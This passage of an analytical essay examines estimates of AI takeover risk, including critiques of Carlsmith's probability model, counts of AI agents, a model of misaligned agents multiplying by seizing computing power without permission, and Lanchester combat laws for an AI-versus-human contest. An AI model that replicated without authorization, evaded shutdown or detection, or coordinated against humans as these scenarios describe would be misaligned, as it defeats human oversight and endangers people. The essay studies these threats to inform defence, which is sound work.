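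Leopold Aschenbrenner assigned disempowerment a probability of only 20%. He thought humans could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time. He reasoned that there would be many competing systems, that people could control access to computer chips, and that other AI would help.

Soares thinks the decisive moment comes much earlier. In his view, an AI that thinks well enough could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. This would mostly take thinking, since the AI could hire people over the internet for the physical work. Humans would have the harder task of preventing every such attack without wrecking the world themselves.

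In his published replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith questioned whether such abilities would arrive all at once. The first airplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one crossed the Atlantic. He also found it harder to tell a convincing story of sudden takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares thought the case for such an advantage was nearly conclusive. They disagree about how much of an advantage one side could gain from thinking alone, and multiplying the probabilities of the premises does not help settle that.

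### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares said his own 77% was low partly because of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which Grace also suspected in her own model. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the fallacy, which covers several different mistakes.

People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If no step gets more than 80%, the product is at most 33% for five steps and 11% for ten. Splitting an argument into enough steps can therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely.

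People can also easily forget that each probability after the first should assume the earlier steps are true. Someone who forgets this counts the same doubt twice, as in the earlier example of deployment and takeover. A six-step argument has five such probabilities, so this mistake can happen five times.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if one of the premises is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. This is why Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, he doubted that such scenarios made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, twice the product.

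Kokotajlo's overall estimate shows how a reviewer might allow for these problems. His credences multiply to 44%, but his estimate was 65%.

Defenders of the method reply that multiplying is not itself a mistake. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and this is always true, however closely the events are connected. If the answer is too low, at least one of the probabilities must be too low, or the events must leave out some of the ways the conclusion could come true. Carlsmith adds that refusing to split an argument has its own danger, since it can hide how many things have to happen.

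A forecaster in the same discussion said that good forecasters often split questions into steps like this. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. After a border incident, for example, they may immediately think of war, and going through the steps between the incident and a war usually lowers their estimate. But the forecaster had never used more than about four steps.

Carlsmith made his three-premise version partly to check for this problem, and it gave nearly the same answer as the six-premise one. He admitted the check was weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six numbers. The defenders are right about the mathematics, but they have not shown that people can supply good conditional probabilities for six steps in a row. It seems sensible to keep multiplying, but also to make a separate overall estimate and look for the reason if the two differ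 a lot.

### Does doom or survival need many things to go right?

In the six-premise argument, catastrophe happens only if every step does, so a single failed step is enough for survival. Soares and Eli Lifland think this framing encourages optimism because it leaves out the possibility that safety also requires a long list of successes.

As an invented example, suppose four things must all happen to avoid catastrophe: researchers find a way to align powerful AI, every developer who needs the method uses it, nobody later removes the protection, and people use the safe systems to end the danger for good. If each step has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all four is 24%, and the chance of catastrophe is 76%.

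A person's chances of doom and survival must add up to 100%, so anyone who gets 5% from one way of setting out the question and 76% from the other has made a mistake somewhere. The survival list may leave out second chances, such as catching a dangerous system after release. The doom list may count a world as safe because nothing terrible has happened by 2070, even though misaligned systems might still be around after that.

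Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of survival by negating the same six premises, and got a 95% chance. This tests whether the wording affects his answers, but not whether he has thought of the right premises. The forecaster in the forum discussion warned that lists of possible routes to an outcome can mislead in the other direction, because several routes that each seem "not too improbable" can make the outcome seem likely when it isn't.

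One critic in that discussion objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe implies 95% confidence that it will not happen, which is a strong claim about an unprecedented technology. Carlsmith agreed that cautious planners should consider the higher estimates, but he did not want to raise his best guess just to be careful. That seems right, because a plan can allow for error without treating the worst estimate as the most likely.

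### Adding a second route to catastrophe

A model can include several routes if it multiplies the probabilities along each route and then adds the results. The economists Growiec and Prettner do this with a tree of four questions. Will transformative AI (their term for AI that can do all economically valuable work) arrive within the chosen period? If so, will it take over the important decisions? If it does, will its goals be misaligned? If its goals are good at first, will it refuse correction when they later turn out to be wrong?

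They write p₁ to p₄ for the chances of answering yes to each question. The formula is

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

On the first route, the AI has bad goals when it takes over. On the second, it starts with good goals, but something changes. It might learn new facts or cause pollution whose effects appear only decades later, and by then nobody can make it change course. The two routes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

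If all four chances are 50%, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. The paper includes several made-up sets of values to show how people could reach the published estimates. Three of these sets give similar totals in different ways.

| Chance of arrival | Chance of takeover | Chance of bad goals | Chance it resists correction | Bad goals from the start | Goes wrong later | Total |
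|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 15.2% |

In the middle row, the later danger is the larger one, so a model with only the first route would leave out more than half of the risk.

The tree still does not model a contest for control. It has a single probability of takeover, which covers both AI that seizes control and AI that people hand decisions to because it is cheaper and faster. In the tree, a takeover by an AI with bad goals always leads to doom.

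The order of the questions can also lead people to enter the wrong numbers. The question about takeover comes before the one about goals, so p₃ is the share of systems with bad goals among those that have already taken over. Suppose half of all transformative AI systems have bad goals, and that these take over 60% of the time, while those with good goals do so 20% of the time. Then 40% of all systems take over, and three quarters of those have bad goals. Leaving out the chance that transformative AI arrives, entering 50% for p₃ would give 20% for the first route instead of the correct 30%.

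Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object more generally to models that multiply the same list of factors for every kind of danger. If risk equals capability times autonomy times access and so on, the risk is zero whenever any factor is zero. But a system with no autonomy can still help a terrorist, and one with no access to tools can still influence the world through the people who read its answers, so each kind of danger needs its own list of factors.

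This does not refute Carlsmith, who multiplies the conditional probabilities of events rather than scores for dangerous properties, and who set out to cover only one route. The Sienickis use the same multiplication rule themselves. They divide the existential outcomes, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its civilization or its say over the future, into those that involve a great catastrophe and those that do not:

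P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

Carlsmith's damage premise requires AI systems to cause a trillion dollars of damage, but they might gain control without doing so, through legal business, persuasion and people's growing dependence on them. Some participants in the workshop on his model thought the premise fit such takeovers poorly.

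For illustration, suppose the catastrophe is damage on that scale. In Carlsmith's model, it has a 13.5% chance of happening and leads to permanent disaster 38% of the time, which gives the model's overall estimate of 5.1%. If humans also lost control quietly in 3% of the worlds without the catastrophe (an invented figure), the total would rise by 2.6 points to 7.7%.

### From single numbers to ranges

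So far each input has been a single number, but nobody knows these numbers to within a few percentage points. When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest values he found plausible, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how the results are distributed between the extremes. A computer picks a random value for each premise from a range that the modeler considers plausible, then multiplies the six values. After ten thousand repetitions, the modeler can see what share of the products is below 1%, what share is above 20%, and what the median is. Carlsmith tried a rough version and found that it narrowed his range somewhat, as expected, because six separate draws are rarely all high or all low.

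Martin, Chrisman and Englander built a more elaborate version in Analytica, a program in which users lay out a model as a diagram and can enter a range of values for any part of it. Users can enter their own assumptions for Carlsmith's premises and see how the result changes. The model separates uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen from disagreement among experts about its probability. That disagreement is unusually large for AI, where two experts may answer 15% and 80% to the same question.

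Bates, who has a background in health economics, took his ranges from a survey of 42 people he recruited from online communities interested in AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginal experts. He asked about steps similar to Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline and assuming that human-level AI gets built. He added a question to exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately orders an AI to cause.

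The average answers multiply to 18.7%:

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 = 0.187

For the experts alone, the product is 29.6%. They differed most from the whole group on disempowerment, which they put at 75.9% on average, compared with 57.0% for everyone. The survey was small, and Bates acknowledges that respondents interpreted some questions differently, such as what counted as "aligned".

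Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study why we see no signs of aliens. It uses the whole spread of answers for each step instead of the average, which produces a spread of products. Bates's headline estimate fell to 1.6%. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, because more than half of the products were below that figure.

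### How the median can be far below the mean

No new fact about AI explains this drop. It comes from the way products behave when the inputs are very uncertain.

In an invented example, an argument has four steps. We don't know whether each step is easy, with a 90% chance of happening, or hard, with a 10% chance, and we consider both equally likely. The average chance for each step is 50%, so multiplying the four averages gives 6.25%. The table groups the 16 equally likely combinations of easy and hard steps by the number of easy steps.

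| Easy steps | Share of possible worlds | Chance of catastrophe in such a world | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 65.61% | 4.10 |
| 3 | 25% | 7.29% | 1.82 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.81% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.09% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 6.25% | 0.01% | under 0.01 |

The median world has a risk of 0.81%, about an eighth of the mean. A single hard step makes a world fairly safe, and most worlds have at least one. But nearly two thirds of the mean comes from the one combination in sixteen where all the steps are easy.

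A decision about how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe should generally use the mean. If 1,600 civilizations were in this position, 100 for each combination, about 100 of them, or 6.25%, would suffer the catastrophe. Someone who used the median would expect only 13. If you don't know which of these civilizations is yours, your chance of catastrophe is 6.25%, even though most of them are safer than that.

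The median instead indicates what sort of world we probably live in. The spread is also useful, because it shows how much we could gain by finding out more. In the example, learning that the first step is hard would lower the risk to 1.25%, and learning that it is easy would raise it to 11.25%. Bates would similarly like funders to put much more effort into finding out whether our world is a high-risk one, starting with whether alignment turns out to be easy, and this is good advice even if one rejects his 1.6% figure.

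His essay's slogan, "means are misleading", is harder to accept. If a simulation draws each input independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the input means, however wide the ranges are. So if the survey averages are arithmetic means, a simulation based on the same answers should also have a mean of about 18.7%. The simulation would show that the risk is concentrated in a minority of worlds, but the overall risk would be no smaller.

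Readers made a related objection under the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*. One asked what could justify using a geometric mean of odds across possible worlds. If two equally likely worlds have risks of 50% and 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, which is the actual chance of catastrophe for someone who doesn't know which world they are in. As odds, the risks are 1 to 1 and 1 to 99. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, which is about 1 to 10, or a 9% risk.

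Another reader considered this kind of averaging a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. That may well be true, since one eccentric forecaster can distort an ordinary average. But the survey contains 42 people's opinions about one world, and treating their answers as 42 possible worlds requires a further argument.

### When the inputs move together

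Drawing each input separately also combines an optimist's estimate for one premise with a pessimist's estimate for the next. Real people's opinions on the premises tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks alignment is hard often also thinks that governments will respond badly and that humans will lose.

Nine of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a credence for each of its six premises. Averaging their credences for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own credences first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. A simulation that drew each premise's credence independently from these answers would therefore have a mean half as high as the average of the reviewers' own results.

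Nine people are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely, and Kokotajlo and Lifland account for most of the higher figure. But an effect in this direction would be expected if people who give high probabilities for some steps also tend to give them for others. In Bates's survey, people also gave a higher figure when he asked for the overall risk directly (23.2% on average, and 39.1% among the experts). Correlated answers might partly explain this, as might routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

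A model's inputs can be correlated because of conditions in the world as well as people's temperaments. If AI improves very quickly, developers have less time to test it and governments have less time to react, so the chances of damage and disempowerment both rise. A modeler can account for this by sampling the speed of progress first, then sampling the other inputs from ranges that depend on it.

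### When the structure itself may be wrong

No amount of sampling will reveal a route that the model leaves out. Bates searched two forums for models with explicit steps and probabilities and found eleven, but ten were reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's structure. Their spread can measure how much people disagree about his premises, but not how the result would change if he had chosen the wrong ones. Bates's own survey has the same limitation because it uses the same premises.

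Changing the structure of the argument can raise or lower the estimated risk. One later analysis allowed for uncertainty about whether a solution to alignment or an AI catastrophe would come first, which lowered the estimate by about a third. Adding the possibility of a quiet loss of control raises it, as in the example above.

You can allow for such mistakes by giving several models a weight and averaging their results. Suppose you have 90% confidence in a model that gives 5% and 10% confidence in one that gives 60% because survival needs many successes. Your overall estimate is then 10.5%, more than twice what your favorite model gives. You can include general doubts about detailed stories of the far future in the same way. Carlsmith felt that such stories are generally wrong, and participants in the workshop suggested giving these doubts the same weight as the model. If the doubts alone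 would lead you to 1%, averaging that equally with the 5% model gives 3%.

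## How many AI agents could there be, and could they multiply without permission?

Grace's model has no figure for how much thinking AI will do, and Carlsmith's has none for how many misaligned systems there would be. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, estimated how many AI systems there could be, to argue that systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

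### From one trained system to millions of copies

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards, and the computers that did the training can then run copies of the result. Karnofsky took his values from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had compared the computing needs of AI with those of the human brain. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do when working remotely. His calculation counts *operations*, which are single steps of arithmetic:

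1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could run 300 million copies for a year each instead of one copy for 300 million years. That number is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the number could then grow into the billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

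Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run would give 30 million copies. A developer who had rented the computers for training would also have to pay for them again to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that anyone who had raised the money for a speculative project could surely raise as much again once it had worked.

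The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* also divides the available computing power by what one AI system needs. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, here a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can.) It uses several methods to estimate what one system would need. The next table gives its results for 2030, all based on a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Except in the brain row, a system counts as one AGI if it produces ten words per second.

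| Assumption about the cost of running one AGI | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to the cost of training | 8,000 |
| It follows from projections of model size and chips | 20 million |
| It equals the computing power of a human brain | 22 million |
| The cost per word stays where it was in 2024 | 6.1 billion |

The largest result is nearly 800,000 times the smallest. The essay treats the assumption behind the smallest result as the least justifiable and concludes that the first AGIs would probably number between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions.

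### Estimates for systems that already exist

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the amount of text OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing in 2025 with the amount a person thinks, reads and writes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, counted both in *tokens*, pieces of text about three quarters of a word long.

Epoch used OpenAI's hardware and the number of messages people sent to estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By token count, GPT-5's daily output therefore matched that of about 80 million human workers.

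But a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a human one. METR, an organization that measures what AI can do, has collected a set of software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on those that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 400,000 and 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would have given only about 100,000.

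The estimate of seven million digital workers covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so they could not have replaced seven million people. A digital worker's value also varies among those tasks. According to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, an AI agent can write code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, but is no faster at clicking through ordinary desktop software.

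OpenAI has since acquired more chips. Epoch based its estimate on the company having the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a common type of AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the figure at 1.7 million for the end of 2025. If nothing else changed, the estimate of 7 million digital workers would rise to about 11 million.

Counting only the agents on one company's computers may understate how many there could be. A reader of *Counting AGIs* argued that if an AI escaped human control, or if anyone could download it, copies might soon be running on most of the world's computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Scaling up the 11 million by that share gives roughly 70 to 110 million digital workers worldwide. The personal blog's worldwide estimate is 6.8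 million, so even the present number is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

Forecasts for the near future estimate both how many AI copies could run and how fast they would think. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027. Each would think 50 times as fast as a person, and together they would use 6% of the company's computing power. By speed alone, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

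### Agent populations in 2026

Companies have begun to report how many agents they run at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. All the agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

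Those tokens come to about 35 billion a day. That equals the work of 150,000 people by Epoch's comparison with human thinking speed, or 4,000 to 44,000 by its comparison with METR's tasks. It is only 0.2% of Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's daily token output in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 hardware could have supported about 500 efforts of this size, or five million agents, if the newer model needed no more computing power per token than GPT-5, though it may well need more.

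Anthropic had even more agents at work, with about 30,000 doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. A monitoring system checks every action before an agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the company also committed to letting outside evaluators check such numbers.

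A blocked action may be an ordinary mistake, so we can't infer from 20,000 of them how many agents are misaligned. The two companies' totals also leave out the agents their customers run. "Agent" may mean something different in each report, and 10,000 agents could even count as a single unit under Crawley and Tanaka's method.

### Growth without cooperation

People started all of these agents on purpose. Crawley and Tanaka ask when a group of misaligned agents could grow by itself, by gaining access to computing power and running more agents there. In the simplest version of their model, each agent tries this alone. The model uses these quantities:

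- *N* is the number of agents in the group.
- *q* is the chance that one agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds.
- *μ* (mu) is the fraction of its agents that the group loses during one round of attempts, for example because they run out of money or someone shuts them down.
- *τ* (tau) is the average length of a round.

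If *dN/dt* is the speed at which the number of agents changes, then

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

In each round the group gains κqN agents and loses μN, so it grows if *q* is greater than μ ÷ κ. Suppose that a successful attempt adds one agent on average (κ = 1) and that the group loses 20% of its agents per round (μ = 0.2). The break-even success rate is then 20%. If each agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the group shrinks by about a tenth per round, whether it has 16 agents or 16 million, because gains and losses are both proportional to the number of agents.

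A developer could therefore test a single agent and learn whether any number of them would grow, provided that they never helped one another.

### How cooperation creates a critical population

In the second version of the model, all the agents work on one attempt together. They can divide up the work and share what they discover, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka replace *q* with *p(N)*, the chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds:

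τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

After a success, the group now adds κ agents for every agent it already has. The break-even success rate, p_crit, is still μ ÷ κ, but a group can reach that rate by growing.

To work out how *p(N)* rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each step further into the tree multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each extra bit of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that were still unsolved, and that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. Together these assumptions give

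p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N ÷ N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group and p_ref is its success rate. The *cooperation gain*, β (beta), measures how much additional agents help. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). With a gain of 0.035, for example, doubling cuts the chance of failure by 2.4%, so if 16 agents fail 90% of the time, 32 agents fail 87.8% of the time.

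The critical population, N_crit, is the size at which *p(N)* equals the break-even rate. Solving for it gives

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and they succeed 10% of the time. The break-even rate is 20% and the cooperation gain is 0.035:

N_crit = 16 × (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^(1/0.035) = 16 × 1.125^28.6 ≈ 463

The laboratory's 16 agents would dwindle, but 500 copies of the same model, each no more capable, would be expected to multiply. A laboratory that saw only the 16 might mistakenly conclude that the model was safe. Ecologists call this dependence on population size a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

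If the cooperation gain doubles to 0.07, the exponent falls by half:

N_crit = 16 × 1.125^14.3 ≈ 86

The next table shows what other changes would do to the example.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Cooperation gain of 0.07 instead of 0.035 | 86 |
| Cooperation gain of 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Break-even rate of 25% instead of 20% | 2,930 |
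| Break-even rate of 30% | 21,000 |

Small changes in the inputs have large effects because the formula raises a ratio to a high power. This makes the critical population hard to predict, since a modest error in measuring any input could change it tenfold. It also means defenders can raise the critical population substantially by inflicting modestly higher losses. If each success adds one agent per existing agent, raising the losses per round from 20% to 30% raises the critical population from 463 to 21,000.

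### What happens just above the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka call growth above the critical population a takeoff, but it may begin slowly. If each success adds one agent per existing agent, a group of 1,000 would succeed 22% of the time, grow by about 2% per round, and need about 23 rounds to double. Doubling would take about a day if a round lasts an hour, and more than five months if a round lasts a week. Crawley and Tanaka do not estimate how long a round lasts.

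The equation also describes the average result of many attempts, and one group's luck may be quite different. Take a group of 2,930 agents, which succeeds 25% of the time. In a round that succeeds, it doubles and loses a fifth of its original number, so it ends up 1.8 times as large. In a round that fails, it only suffers the loss and ends up 0.8 times as large. On average it grows by 5% per round. But if it has ordinary luck and succeeds once in four rounds, its size changes by a factor of

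1.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92

It has shrunk by 8%, even though it started with more than six times the critical population. The average is positive only because a few lucky groups grow very large. Similarly, a few very dangerous worlds made up most of the mean risk in the earlier example of easy and hard steps. Chance matters less if each success adds only a few agents, or if the agents make many separate attempts.

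### Are larger groups easier to catch?

The model assumes that the group loses the same fraction of its agents however large it is. That may be reasonable for agents whose budgets run out, but it seems less plausible for agents that people find and shut down, since a large group uses more computing power, sends more messages and leaves more traces. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this and suggest letting the loss rate depend on the group's size.

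The assumption is crucial in the example. Doubling the group raises its success rate by only about two percentage points. If doubling also raised the losses per round by two points or more, and each success still added one agent per existing agent, the group would never gain more than it lost, so there would be no critical population.

Losses could also fall as the group grows, if a bigger group is better at avoiding detection, and the threshold would then be lower than the model predicts. But if all the agents depend on one company's model or one source of computing power, a single decision could stop most of them at once, even if the group is above the threshold.

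### Would there be enough computing power?

The model also assumes that more computing power is always available. Crawley and Tanaka mean this to hold only over a limited range of sizes, and it cannot hold forever. A group that started with 463 agents and kept doubling would pass 100 million after 18 doublings. By the rough calculation above, all the world's AI chips could support about that many digital workers at the end of 2025.

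Growth would probably stop well before that. As an invented example, suppose the computers the group could ever reach have room for only 2 million agents, and each success adds fewer agents as that room fills up. With the other values unchanged, the group would level off at just under a million, because with nearly half the room taken, its successes would only replace the agents it loses.

How many unauthorized agents could run depends on how busy the world's computers are. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how many tokens the world's present chips could produce, but treats future demand as much harder to forecast. If legitimate customers want every chip, unauthorized agents have to displace some of them, and those customers are likely to notice. Agents running on idle machines may attract less attention if companies build more capacity than they need.

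### Do more agents always help?

In the main version of the model, ten times as many agents do ten times as much useful work. Large groups of people rarely manage this, and AI agents may not either, since they may repeat one another's work or wait for a controller to read their results. Crawley and Tanaka try three alternatives, keeping the other values in the example the same.

If useful work grows more slowly than the group (in proportion to *N*^0.72), the critical population rises from 463 to about 1,714.

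Useful work may instead level off, for instance because all results must pass through one evaluator. With a leveling-off scale of 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550, not much higher than before. But if the cooperation gain is below about 0.026, no group can grow, because extra agents stop helping before the group reaches the break-even rate.

If extra agents eventually get in the way, a group can grow only while its size is within a certain range. In the paper's example, groups of between about 761 and 2,610 agents grow, and smaller or larger ones shrink. This result requires congestion that the agents cannot avoid. If they could leave some members idle or split into separate teams, useful work would level off instead of falling.

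Some obstacles might also be too hard for any number of agents. In the main formula, the success rate approaches 100% as the group grows. But if 85% of attempts would fail however many agents worked on them, the success rate could never exceed 15%, and a group that needed a 20% success rate to maintain its size would always shrink.

### Has anyone measured a threshold?

Nobody has yet measured a critical population for real AI agents. Crawley and Tanaka chose the values in their example to illustrate the model, and they say the example does not establish whether current populations are close to a threshold.

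The formula for *p(N)* was compared with published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort. The cooperation gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a test of whether agents could exploit known software flaws, and between 0.113 and 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches.

The example's value of 0.035 is therefore reasonable for the software test, but a value of 0.025 would give a threshold of about 1,780, and 0.069 would give 88. Each fitted curve also uses only three group sizes, and many other curves would fit those points but give very different predictions for 500 agents. Neither test requires agents to add members to their group, which would involve many other steps.

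There is a little evidence from larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment with up to 1,024 agents, in which success at reproducing software rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of agents. This fits the formula over a limited range, although the task was again different.

They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how the success rate changes. Developers would repeat this for every new model, because a more capable agent lowers the threshold. This seems sensible given that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem when its published results for groups of agents on security tasks covered at most 16 agents. The tests would not be a complete safeguard, because they have to reproduce the losses that agents would suffer outside the laboratory, and those losses are not well known either.

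### Why a growing population is not yet in control

A population of AI agents could grow for a long time without gaining any control over the long-run future. Criminals already make money by mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but this does not put them in charge of the countries where those computers are. AI agents would likewise depend on electricity, chips and networks that people operate, unless they secured their own.

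In the model, an agent belongs to the group if it helps add more agents. These agents may have quite different long-term goals, since extra computing power is useful for almost any goal. They could cooperate while the group grows, then come into conflict over what to do next. New members might also differ from the original ones, but the model holds the mix of agents fixed.

People would also respond more strongly as the number of agents grew. One company's security staff might handle a few hundred stray agents, but a million would probably be an international emergency. The group's loss rate when it was small would therefore be a poor guide to its later losses. The success of the response would depend on the agents' capabilities as well as their number.

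Karnofsky thought that a large enough population could get past these obstacles. He argued that agents with human-level skills could find human allies, earn money and establish themselves somewhere safe from shutdown. From there they could build the means to overpower everyone else. But he assumed from the start that AI systems around the world, including many that people were relying on for help, would work together against humans. If those systems stayed loyal, they would belong on the human side of his calculation. A developer that can run 300 million misaligned copies of a system could also run as many aligned ones, if it knew how to make them.

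Misaligned agents might not need to multiply by themselves. Karnofsky expected AI systems to become numerous mainly because people would find it profitable to make more of them. If a tenth of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform were misaligned and able to cooperate unnoticed, those 3,000 agents would already be more than six times the critical population in Crawley and Tanaka's example.

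## Do greater numbers or greater capability decide a contest?

A group of AI agents above the critical population can grow, but it may still lose to the people who try to stop it. To estimate its chances, we need a rule that predicts the outcome from each side's numbers and capability. Military analysts and economists have several such rules, which differ widely on how much capability makes up for being outnumbered.

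### Lanchester's two laws

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for how two forces wear each other down. The result depends on whether several units can attack the same opponent at once.

If every fight is a duel, the extra units of a larger force wait their turn to fight. Suppose each AI agent defeats ten ordinary opponents, on average, before one of them stops it. Then 1,000 agents are an even match for 10,000 opponents. This is the *linear law*, in which a side's strength is its number of units times the effectiveness of each unit.

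Numbers matter more if units can gang up on an opponent. Let *A* be the number of AI agents and *H* the number of units on the human side, and let *a* and *h* be the number of opponents that one unit of each side can put out of action per day. Then

dA/dt = −h × H

dH/dt = −a × A

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many opponents are attacking it. If we multiply the first equation by a × A and the second by h × H, the right-hand sides become equal, and it follows that

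a × A² − h × H² = constant

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains that because this quantity never changes sign, only one of the two sides can ever be wiped out. The winner is the side that starts with more effectiveness times the *square* of its numbers, which is why this is called the *square law*. For 1,000 agents that are each ten times as effective as an ordinary unit, the break-even point is

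10 × 1,000² = 1 × H²

H = 1,000 × √10 ≈ 3,160

So about 3,160 ordinary units are enough, instead of 10,000. With those numbers, each agent has 3.16 opponents attacking it and lasts less than a third as long as it would in a duel. Although it does damage ten times as fast as an ordinary unit, it destroys only 3.16 of them before it is destroyed.

| Effectiveness of each agent, compared with an ordinary unit | Ordinary units that match 1,000 agents, linear law | Ordinary units that match 1,000 agents, square law |
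|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,410 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3,160 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |

Which side wins can depend on which law is used. If 5,000 ordinary units face the 1,000 agents that are ten times as effective, the agents win under the linear law with 500 left. Under the square law, the ordinary units win with about 3,870 left.

The square law is especially bad for a lone AI agent. To match a million opponents who can all attack it, the agent would have to be a trillion times as effective as one of them, compared with a million times under the linear law. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, which equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, would each have to be as effective as about 17 people under the linear law and about 280 under the square law. If the copies outnumbered people two to one, each would need to be only a quarter as effective as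 a person to match them under the square law.

### Which law would apply?

According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the linear law suits ancient combat with hand weapons and modern indirect fire, while the square law suits direct fire. Artillery follows the linear law because gunners fire into an area rather than at particular targets. A larger force in that area gives them more to hit, which cancels part of the benefit of its numbers.

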